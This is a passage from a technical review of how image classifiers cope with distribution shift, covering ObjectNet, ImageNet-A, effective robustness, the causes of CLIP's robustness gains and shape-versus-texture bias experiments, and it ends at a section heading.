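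With that code the average gain was larger, at 20 to 30 points, but Borji's scores on the full pictures were lower than the published ones. This may be because Barbu and colleagues averaged predictions over several altered copies of each picture. Borji could not check, because they had not released their code. Subtracting the more reliable gain of 10 to 15 points from the original drop leaves a drop of 25 to 35 points. Even in Borji's most generous case, which adds 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points remains.

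Even the smaller figure needs careful interpretation. A person who draws a box tells the network where to look, and no one does that for the photos on a phone. Barbu and colleagues also described their objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, often against uncluttered backgrounds, so they and Borji disagree about how much clutter there is to remove. But Borji found pictures with wrong labels, including a pillow and a skirt, and others that most people would fail to recognise, such as a tennis racket at an extreme angle. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, reported that the pictures hardest for networks were often hard for people too. The 95% human score came from people who named the objects present in a scene, which is easier in some ways than giving one name to a cropped object. With fairer labels and a fairer comparison the gap might shrink further, but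 Borji concluded in both papers that networks still failed badly on ObjectNet.

### ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for photographs that networks misclassify. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that nobody should confuse and downloaded pictures of them from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and DuckDuckGo. Then they ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of every picture. They discarded a picture if the networks got any crop right or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same mistake, such as labelling a Persian cat as a lynx, could appear. Finally, graduate students kept the clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

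The dragonfly class of ImageNet-A began with 81,413 pictures. ResNet-50 failed outright on 8,925 of them, about one in nine. The limit on repeated mistakes reduced these to 1,452, and the students picked 80, about one in a thousand of the original pictures. The whole test set has 7,500 pictures. The word "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to this selection, since nobody altered the pictures.

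Ordinary networks get at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17%. A low score was expected from this design, because the filter had removed everything such networks could handle. But networks that had no part in the filtering did just as badly, with VGG-19 scoring 2.11% and DenseNet-121 scoring 2.16%, while the students got about 90%. Networks made mistakes by taking wooden backgrounds as a sign of nails and feeders as a sign of hummingbirds. They also called a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel depending on the video frame.

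Hendrycks and colleagues then tried three kinds of remedy, in one of the earlier direct tests of scale on natural photographs. Changes to the training pictures helped least. Adversarial training lowered the score to 1.68%. Training on pictures with swapped textures, the remedy Geirhos and colleagues had proposed for texture bias, added 0.13 points. The best method, which pastes parts of one picture into another, reached 7.3%. More data did somewhat better. A ResNet-50 first trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million pictures, roughly ten times the usual number, scored 11.4%. Scene photographs did not help, and training on 80% of ImageNet-A itself produced no clear gain on the other 20%.

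Larger and better-designed networks gained the most. With the training data held at the usual 1.28 million pictures, ResNet-152 scored 6.1% against 2.2% for the 50-layer version, and Res2Net, a redesigned 152-layer network, scored 22.4%. A later revision of the paper added three sizes of DeiT, which replaces convolutions with the transformer design common in language models. They scored 7%, 19% and 28%, from smallest to largest. DeiT also trains on heavily altered pictures, so design and size do not explain the whole jump from ResNet. Still, the three DeiT sizes, like the ResNets, are evidence that more parameters can help on difficult photographs without more training pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues called better architectures a promising path, a more hopeful view than that of Barbu and colleagues.

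Taori and colleagues found that part of this progress came from how the test was built. ImageNet-A had been filtered using ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. The researchers compared this to SWAG, a language test also filtered against existing models. When SWAG appeared, the best model scored 59% and an expert human scored 85%. Two months later, Google's BERT scored 86%. Filtering of this kind can produce a test that is hard mainly for the models of its time.

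The part of the ImageNet-A drop that still counts as evidence is therefore the gap in accuracy between people and models that came later or had a different design. For the largest DeiT, this gap was about 60 points. It was measured on the rarest and worst pictures, though, so it is not an estimate of the error rate on ordinary dragonfly photographs.

### A testbed of 204 models

The three sets leave open which models, if any, are unusually robust, since a better model will usually do better on every test. Suppose that model A falls from 80% on the old photos to 75% on the new ones, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. Model B has the higher score on the new photos, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. For their 204 models, Taori and colleagues therefore measured robustness against a baseline. They took the 78 models in the collection that had trained on the standard ImageNet data without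 any special remedy, and worked out what accuracy on a shifted set normally goes with a given accuracy on the original. Call this baseline β. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. A model on the trend scores zero.

To find β, they first stretched both accuracies with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which does much the same job as the scale that Recht and colleagues used. They then fitted a straight line in the stretched space, so that

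logit(β(x)) = a × logit(x) + b

For ImageNet-V2 the line explained nearly all the variation among standard models (r² = 1.00), and for ObjectNet it explained 95%.

Two models from the table above are enough to draw a rough version of the line. AlexNet's 56.5% on the old photos and 44.0% on the new ones become 0.26 and −0.24 on the logit scale, and PNASNet-5's 82.9% and 72.2% become 1.58 and 0.95. The line through these points has a = 0.91 and b = −0.48. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old photos, which is 1.28 on the logit scale, so the line predicts 0.91 × 1.28 − 0.48 = 0.69, or 66.5%, on the new ones. It actually scored 67.0%. Its effective robustness is therefore 0.5 points, a difference small enough to be chance on a test of 10,000 pictures. ResNet-152 was much more accurate than AlexNet and about as robust as its accuracy predicts.

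For a model with 95% accuracy on the old photos, the stretched line predicts 90% on the new photos, a drop of 5 points, whereas the straight line from Recht and colleagues predicts a drop of nearly 10. The stretched line fits the data better and implies that the gap in points closes as accuracy nears 100%. It also implies that a model with 95% accuracy on the old photos makes two errors on the new photos for every one on the old, up from 1.6 for PNASNet-5. On the evidence of 2019 and 2020, ordinary progress would shrink the gap slowly, and networks would continue to make more errors on the new photos than on the old.

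The collection included 86 models with a deliberate fix, such as adversarial training, altered training pictures or a modified architecture. On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, most of these fixes made little or no difference beyond their effect on ordinary accuracy. Success against artificial blur, noise and weather had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, and the correlation for success against adversarial attacks was −0.05.

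A remedy can also lift a model above the line while lowering its accuracy on the shifted set. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted set after a remedy is applied. In one test, researchers took runs of nearly identical video frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 networks among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they were on average less accurate on those frames than the plain ResNet-50.

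### The uneven effect of more data

Taori and colleagues found gains from more varied data in a group of 30 models trained on far more pictures than standard ImageNet contains. The group included five sizes of BiT (Big Transfer), a Google family that first trains on a larger part of the ImageNet collection and then adjusts to the 1,000 standard classes. Essentially the same method had raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A to 11.4%. The group also included Noisy Student, another Google network, which learned from 300 million pictures in the company's JFT-300M collection using labels that an earlier network had assigned.

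Noisy Student was among the most accurate models of its day. The linear trend across standard models predicted that a model with its ImageNet score would lose 8.6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, and it lost 7.5. Its effective robustness was the difference, 1.1 points. Training on hundreds of times more pictures than ImageNet contains had closed about an eighth of the expected gap.

Two other outliers that Taori and colleagues named did slightly better. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above the line, and a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above it. The gains did not follow the amount of data, since the ResNet-152 had by far the smallest training set of the three. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, the same collection as Noisy Student, was 0.23 points below the line. Noisy Student differed from it in architecture,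 size and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

Taori and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by shrinking ImageNet. They cut the training set by factors of 2 to 32, down to about 40,000 pictures, and in a separate test cut the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125. The smaller sets gave less accurate networks, but every network stayed on the line, so within this range more pictures of the same kind raised accuracy without changing effective robustness. Geirhos and colleagues would have expected much the same from their stars and moons example. Taori and colleagues cautioned that random cuts may not imitate the growth of a real collection, which usually becomes more varied as it grows, and that more data might improve effective robustness only above ImageNet's size.

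ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, whereas ImageNet's makers told their workers to leave out drawings and paintings. Some models with extra training data were as much as 29.1 points above the line on ImageNet-R, against about 2 points at best on ImageNet-V2. The variety of the extra data may explain the difference. Big web collections probably contain plenty of the artwork that ImageNet left out, but they have no obvious advantage on Flickr photographs chosen to look like ImageNet. Other methods also helped on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above the line, and a method that distorts the training pictures added 11.2 points. The rule that remedies add nothing therefore holds for new photographs but not for new styles of picture.

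In 2020, Taori and colleagues concluded that even a thousand times more data left models far from closing the accuracy gap, and that robustness on real photographs "will likely require new algorithmic ideas". The first CLIP-style models appeared the following year. They trained on captions instead of fixed labels, and scored far higher on the new test sets than earlier models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

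## CLIP-style models and what caused their gains

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network that learned from pictures and their captions without training on ImageNet's labels. Its best version matched a standard ImageNet network on ImageNet and scored 40 points higher on ObjectNet. CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, including the number and source of its training pictures, its use of captions and its training objective. Over the next three years several groups ran controlled experiments to find out which of these differences mattered.

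### Training on captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Training raises the similarity between each picture's list and its own caption's list, and lowers the similarity between the picture's list and those of other pictures' captions.

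The company's announcement, OpenAI's *CLIP*, describes the training task as matching. For each picture, the network had to pick the caption that came with it from 32,768 captions. If s(i, j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the network gives caption j the probability

p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j) / τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) / τ)

where k runs over all the captions on offer and τ is a small number that controls how strongly the closest match wins. With τ = 0.01, a caption at similarity 0.30 gets about 150 times the probability of one at 0.25. The loss for picture i is −ln p(i | i), which is about 10.4 for a network that guesses blindly among 32,768 captions and falls towards zero as the right caption takes all the probability. The same calculation also runs the other way, with each caption choosing among the pictures.

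Captions often name what is in the picture, so a network that learns to match captions to pictures learns the names of many things. Nobody has to label the pictures, so OpenAI could train on 400 million pairs from the web, over 300 times as many pictures as in the standard ImageNet training set. OpenAI first tried training a network to produce the caption from the picture, but matching was four to ten times as efficient. Training the best model still took two weeks on 256 graphics processors.

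The trained network can sort pictures into classes it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. To separate dogs from cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption closer to each picture. For ImageNet, the user writes a caption for each of the 1,000 classes, and the network sees none of the 1.28 million labelled examples. The wording affects the result, and OpenAI acknowledged that finding a good phrase sometimes took trial and error.

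OpenAI's researchers suspected that ordinary networks do badly on new photos because they "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions. A network trained on ImageNet can use any pattern in ImageNet's photos, including patterns that hold nowhere else. A zero-shot classifier isn't trained on ImageNet, so it can't learn that dataset's peculiarities, but it can still rely on misleading patterns that web pictures and test pictures share.

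### The 2021 comparison

CLIP's developers tested it on seven sets of unaltered pictures: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings), and two sets of video frames. Averaged over the seven sets, ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the seven sets by up to 75%.

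The table compares the best CLIP model with ResNet-101. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so any difference on the other test sets is a difference in effective robustness.

| Test set | Pictures | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test photos | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New Flickr photos, gathered the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
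| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photos that ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The smallest difference, on ImageNet-V2, is still large by earlier standards. The rough line above through AlexNet and PNASNet-5 predicts 64.1% on the new photos for a network that scores 76.2% on the old ones. CLIP therefore has an effective robustness of about 6 points, which is about half of the predicted 12-point drop. The outliers that Taori and colleagues had named reached 1.1 to 2.1 points.

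The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is less informative than it seems. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the network whose mistakes were used to choose ImageNet-A's pictures, so its score was bound to be close to zero, while CLIP differed in both design and training data. ObjectNet is a better test because its makers did not choose pictures based on any network's failures. CLIP more than doubled ResNet-101's score on ObjectNet, but its 72.3% was still well short of the roughly 95% that people had scored in the pilot study.

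Some of CLIP's advantage on the seven datasets came from its flexible labels. One video dataset has a class called "person", which ImageNet lacks. To score an ImageNet network on it, researchers had to count answers such as "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as correct, but CLIP could use the word "person". When its developers replaced ImageNet's class names with each dataset's own, accuracy rose by 26.9 points on that dataset and by 2.3 on ObjectNet, and did not change on the five that already used ImageNet's names. The figures in the table are based on ImageNet's names, so they exclude this gain.

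CLIP also failed on some very easy images. It scored 88% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, while people scored 99.75%. OpenAI cited this as an example of CLIP generalizing poorly to images its training data did not cover. If so, CLIP's high scores on drawings and odd photographs may reflect what its 400 million training images included.

### What training on ImageNet takes back

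If ImageNet's peculiarities cause the gap, training CLIP on ImageNet should bring some of it back. CLIP's developers tested this by keeping the image encoder fixed and training a new final layer on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. The only clear gain, 5.8 points, came on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the drawings, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

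This change removed most of CLIP's effective robustness, even on ImageNet-V2, where its accuracy rose. The retrained CLIP scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNet-V2, while the rough line predicts 75.5% on ImageNet-V2 for a network with that ImageNet accuracy. Its advantage over the line shrank from 6 points to less than half a point.

The developers said they had no confident explanation, but the setup suggests one. Training the final layer left the encoder unchanged, so it can only have changed how much weight each of the encoder's features gets. Suppose one feature responds to a curved outline and another to a fruit bowl. Both help identify bananas in ImageNet's photographs, so training on those photographs gives weight to both, but the bowl feature doesn't help with a drawing of a single banana. When the caption "a photo of a banana" sets the weights instead, they include no information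 about where ImageNet's bananas tend to appear.

CLIP-style models lose their robustness advantage gradually as they are trained on labelled pictures. A final layer trained on 16 labelled pictures per class matched the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet but was less robust, and the advantage kept shrinking as the number of labelled pictures grew. Andreassen and colleagues retrained whole networks, a process known as fine-tuning, and found that effective robustness fell almost steadily throughout.

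Fine-tuning CLIP-style models for higher ImageNet accuracy makes them less robust, but a method called WiSE-FT, which averages the network's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, recovers much of the loss. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tried it on CLIP-style models trained on images from the web. Before fine-tuning, the models averaged 6.0 points above a trend line for ImageNet accuracy on four shifted test sets. Ordinary fine-tuning left them 1.3 points below the line, and averaging put them 8.3 points above it.

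### Scores by 2025

By 2025 several networks had passed CLIP's scores on the difficult photo sets. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a Meta network of the same name, trained on pictures without captions or labels, and compared it with Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, which both learned from captions. The researchers froze each network and trained a final layer on ImageNet, as CLIP's developers had done in their second test, so these scores are not zero-shot.

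| Network | Year | Training signal | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 2021 | Captions | 70.1% | 77.1% | 72.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 2022 | Labels | 81.3% | 78.8% | 69.6% |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | Labels | 83.2% | 83.8% | 74.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | Captions | about level with DINOv3 | above 83.8% | above 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | Captions | about level with DINOv3 | above 83.8% | above 74.3% |
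| DINOv3 | 2025 | Pictures alone | about level with the other two | above 83.8% | above 74.3% |

Google trained ViT-G/14 and ViT-22B on 3 to 4 billion labelled images. They were tested with a slightly different procedure, so small differences between their scores and those of the 2025 models mean little. Among the 2025 models, Perception Encoder did best on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, with DINOv3 close behind and SigLIP 2 third.

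On ImageNet-A, the best networks of 2025 were within about six points of the 90% that the graduate students scored. On ObjectNet they may still have been as much as 20 points below people, although Borji's objections to its labels make the human score uncertain. DINOv3 scored about 13 points higher on ObjectNet than its predecessor, DINOv2, which had been the best network trained on pictures alone. In 2021, captions had seemed to be what set CLIP apart, but in 2025 DINOv3 nearly matched the best networks that used captions without using them itself. An experiment in 2022 had already suggested that captions were not what set CLIP apart.

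### Captions, training objective and source

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) listed five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the source of its images, the captions used in training, the captions used to classify images, and the contrastive training objective. They tried to vary each while holding the others fixed.

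They needed pictures that had both a label and a caption. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, where they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that photographers had written for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. One picture labeled "payphone", for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night". The class name appears somewhere in the text in 94% of cases.

Fang and colleagues then trained the same image network on these pictures both by matching captions, as CLIP does, and with ordinary labels. The caption version scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the label version 48.7%. On shifted test sets, both were about as accurate as the trend predicts from their ImageNet accuracy, and neither came near the effective robustness of OpenAI's models. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness. These networks are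 weak and were trained on fewer than half a million pictures, so the comparison would miss a benefit from captions that appears only at large scale.

A larger experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr pictures with English captions. CLIP-style models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet networks, so Fang and colleagues tested whether the pictures alone would produce the same robustness. They started with a network trained on the pictures without captions, using SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then labelled 1.7 million of the pictures by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, and trained the network further on those, without using a language model at any stage.

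| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then labels from matched words | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two networks had similar effective robustness. Captions had made it easy to collect varied pictures without paying people to label them, but they seem to have contributed little else.

The other two experiments also had negative results. In more than a hundred tests, Fang and colleagues changed the captions CLIP uses to classify, sometimes surrounding the class name with random words. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with matching objectives similar to CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness.

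To rule out training set size as the cause, Fang and colleagues relied mainly on earlier work, including an experiment by Taori and colleagues in which networks trained on subsets of ImageNet all stayed on the line. That experiment used at most 1.28 million pictures, while CLIP was trained on 400 million. Fang and colleagues concluded by elimination that the source of the pictures was almost entirely responsible for CLIP's gains, and they described that source as more diverse. They did not identify which property of the pictures mattered.

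### Six sources of web pictures

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared data sources by training CLIP-style models on pictures and captions from Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two general web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Each of the six sets had between 5 and 15 million pairs.

No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on drawings, and Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, Shutterstock and the two general web collections did much better than the rest. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources fell on the same line. Wikipedia's pictures were carefully curated but did no better than sources with little filtering.

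Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million pairs from Flickr combined with 7.5 million from LAION. The models' effective robustness fell between that of models trained on Flickr alone and on LAION alone, which suggests that variety of sources was not what made models robust. Changing the proportions moved the result smoothly from one to the other. Training on all 30 million pairs raised accuracy, but the models stayed on the same trend line as those trained on the smaller mixture.

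Models trained on two sources combined, with twice as many pictures, were therefore less robust than models trained on the better source alone. This makes "diversity" too vague an explanation. The results fit better with the idea that a source helps when it contains pictures like those in the test. Shutterstock sells illustrations as well as photographs, which may explain its advantage on drawings. Reddit users post snapshots of things they own, which may look more like ObjectNet's pictures of household objects than Flickr's pictures do.

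### The choice of reference test

Effective robustness uses accuracy on ImageNet as its baseline. ImageNet's test photos closely resemble the training data of a network trained on ImageNet, but they resemble CLIP's training data somewhat less. If a network trained on web pictures scores 60% on ImageNet, 75% on web pictures like those it trained on, and 50% on new photos, it looks robust compared with its ImageNet accuracy but brittle compared with its accuracy on web pictures.

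Shi and colleagues found that changing the reference set reversed which models appeared more robust. They compared CLIP-style models trained on YFCC with networks trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet networks did when the reference was held-out YFCC pictures.

Their solution was to use both references at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test set drawn from the other training source, they predict its accuracy on the shifted set, β, from

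logit(β) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

This replaces the line with a plane, fitted for each comparison to about 100 networks, some trained on ImageNet, some on web pictures and some on mixtures. A network's effective robustness is then its distance above or below the plane.

With ImageNet as the only reference, networks trained on LAION pictures averaged 6.0 points above the line, and those trained on ImageNet averaged 5.1 points below it. With both references, both groups averaged 0.0. For YFCC, the advantage fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. The plane also fit much better than the line. On ImageNet-R, it explained 98% of the variation among the networks in the LAION comparison, compared with 22% for the line.

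The correction also worked on public CLIP-style models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit the plane. For models trained on LAION, it reduced the average advantage from 22.6 points to 1.3, though about 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

CLIP's 72% accuracy on ObjectNet is still more than twice ResNet-101's. Shi and colleagues dispute only whether CLIP does better on unfamiliar pictures than its results on familiar ones would suggest. But their second reference set comes from the web, so it probably includes drawings and unusual photographs. Adjusting for accuracy on it removes some of the breadth that made CLIP useful, so someone who wants a phone to recognise a teapot on its side can reasonably prefer the unadjusted figure.

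The method needs a sample of each model's training data, so it cannot be applied to OpenAI's own CLIP, whose training set is private. It also assumes that the web pictures and ImageNet's are fairly similar to each other compared with the shifted sets. This assumption is reasonable when the shifted set consists of drawings, but more doubtful for ImageNet-V2, which its makers designed to resemble ImageNet.

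### Near-copies and drawings in the training data

A collection of 400 million web images may contain the test images or similar ones. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that LAION-400M had near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP-style model classified up to 69% of the drawings correctly when LAION contained copies of them, and 35% when it contained nothing similar.

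To measure how much near-copies of test pictures raised CLIP's scores, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used CLIP's own image encoder to find and remove every picture in a LAION training set that was closer to a test picture than any picture in ImageNet's training set was. For ImageNet-Sketch, they removed 8.3 million of 201 million pictures. A model trained on the rest scored 44.8%, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14%, so near-copies explained only a small part of the advantage. For ObjectNet, removing 266,025 pictures lowered the score from 44.0% to 43.7%. They concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise.

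A year later, some of the same researchers reached a different conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). Removing a near-copy of a sketch of a dog leaves all the other sketches in the collection, and at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 removals were drawings, paintings or other renditions. The 2024 study set out to remove all of them.

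They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases. A picture with fine, realistic texture usually counted as a photograph, and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition. They then trained classifiers on these labels, with a high confidence threshold so that about 98% of accepted pictures would be classified correctly. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because several contained pictures of the wrong kind.

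The table compares three CLIP-style models, each trained on 57 million pairs, by their average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training pictures | Photo test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on photographs. On most rendition sets, the model trained on photographs was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on the same number of random LAION pictures. This ratio stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures.

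This is close to what Geirhos and colleagues had predicted from their stars and moons example. Training on more pictures of the same kind did not make the network ignore what those pictures had in common. But models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what a network learns from photographs carries over to drawings.

In both papers, removing near-copies or renditions from the training data made little difference to results on the photo test sets. In 2024 Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as models trained on ordinary LAION pictures. So drawings in the training data explain CLIP's large gains on drawings but not its gains on photographs.

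### Whether scale fixed it

Model size and data source had different effects in these experiments, as a comparison of OpenAI's CLIP models shows. The smaller model in the table below, ViT-B/32, was trained on the same 400 million pairs as the best one.

| CLIP model, zero-shot | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 56.0% | 31.4% | 44.1% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 76.2% | 70.1% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

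With the data fixed, a larger network that took in more detail from each picture scored 28 points higher on ObjectNet and 46 points higher on ImageNet-A than a smaller one. Different groups scored the two models, so small differences in procedure may account for a little of the gain, but most of it comes directly from more parameters and more computation. According to Fang and colleagues, however, OpenAI found in its tests that the size and design of its CLIP models did not affect their effective robustness. A larger CLIP model moves up a trend line that is determined by the source of its training pictures.

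More training data can improve a CLIP-style model, but the number of pictures can be misleading. A model trained on 15 million picture-caption pairs from YFCC scored 37.9% on ImageNet, far below OpenAI's models, which were trained on 400 million. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues cut LAION from about 400 million pictures to 200 million by removing duplicates and pictures with nearly the same content. A ViT-B/32 trained on the smaller set scored less than a point lower on ImageNet and slightly higher on ObjectNet. They then selected the 100 million pictures most similar to six ImageNet test sets, and a model trained on those roughly matched the one trained on 200 million. Because the selection used the test pictures, it is not a way to build a robust model, but it shows that the other 100 million pictures added almost nothing to these scores.

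Larger networks trained on far larger web collections now recognise most of the photographs that the networks of 2019 got wrong, so "scale fixed it" is a fair summary of the raw scores. But scale alone does not explain the gain on drawings and other renditions, which depended on having renditions in the training data and did not appear with up to 57 million photographs. Web collections included renditions without anyone having to decide in advance which kinds of picture to include. A collection of the same size from a single narrow source would not have provided that coverage.

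The cause of the gains on unusual photographs is still in dispute. Fang and colleagues attribute them to the source of the training pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the apparent gain in effective robustness to the choice of reference test set, although their LAION models kept an advantage of 1.8 points on ObjectNet even with both references. The similarity measurements don't resolve this, because LAION's closest matches to ObjectNet's pictures are about as close as ImageNet's. The measurements also use CLIP's encoder, which may represent an upright chair and an overturned one almost identically and so miss the difference that ObjectNet tests.

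A direct test would repeat the 2024 experiment with a model trained on web photographs that show objects only in ordinary positions. This would require a classifier that can separate ordinary positions from unusual ones across tens of millions of pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose renditions partly because people can define them, and expected other kinds of shift to be harder to define.

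## Texture and shape: experiments that compare models with people

A score on ObjectNet shows how often a network fails, but not which part of the picture misled it. Geirhos and colleagues made their cat in elephant skin to investigate this. They gave people and networks the same pictures, in which the outline suggested one answer and the texture another, and counted how often the answer followed the outline. That share, the shape bias, became the usual measure of whether a network recognises objects the way people do. It rose greatly in some larger models, but since 2025 several groups have argued that it is a poor guide to what networks rely on.

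### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and clock. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, and those for man-made objects often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that four standard networks all labelled correctly.

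They then merged the pictures in pairs by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a neural network's internal measurements of its layout match those of one source picture and the measurements of its surface pattern match those of another. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 category pairings, 1,280 in total. In 80 of them the shape and the texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 where the two conflicted.

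Ten people in a dark room saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise that limits further processing in the brain. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and the researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels onto the same 16 categories. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

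Suppose a network's answer matches the shape's category on 166 of the 1,200 images, the texture's category on 586 and neither on the other 448. Its shape bias is 166 / (166 + 586), or 22%. The 448 other answers don't count, so a network that matched the shape on 40 images, the texture on none and neither on the remaining 1,160 would score 100%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. VGG-16 scored 17.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and GoogLeNet 31.2%. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the four networks, came closest to people at 42.9%. The bias towards texture persisted in a deeper network, a 152-layer ResNet, and in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large photo collection.

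### Training on repainted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet does not require a network to learn shapes. They supported this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that use only small square patches of an image and cannot relate distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of almost any object, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

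They then repainted all of ImageNet, giving each picture the surface of a painting drawn at random from a set of 79,434. Surface pattern was now almost useless for predicting the label, and the 9-pixel BagNet scored only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, with no increase in parameters or in the size of the training set. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that alterations to training pictures, such as blurring, influence the bias more than the network's architecture does.

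This is the stars and moons problem in real photographs, so scaling up the data should have left the bias largely in place.

### Shape bias in larger models

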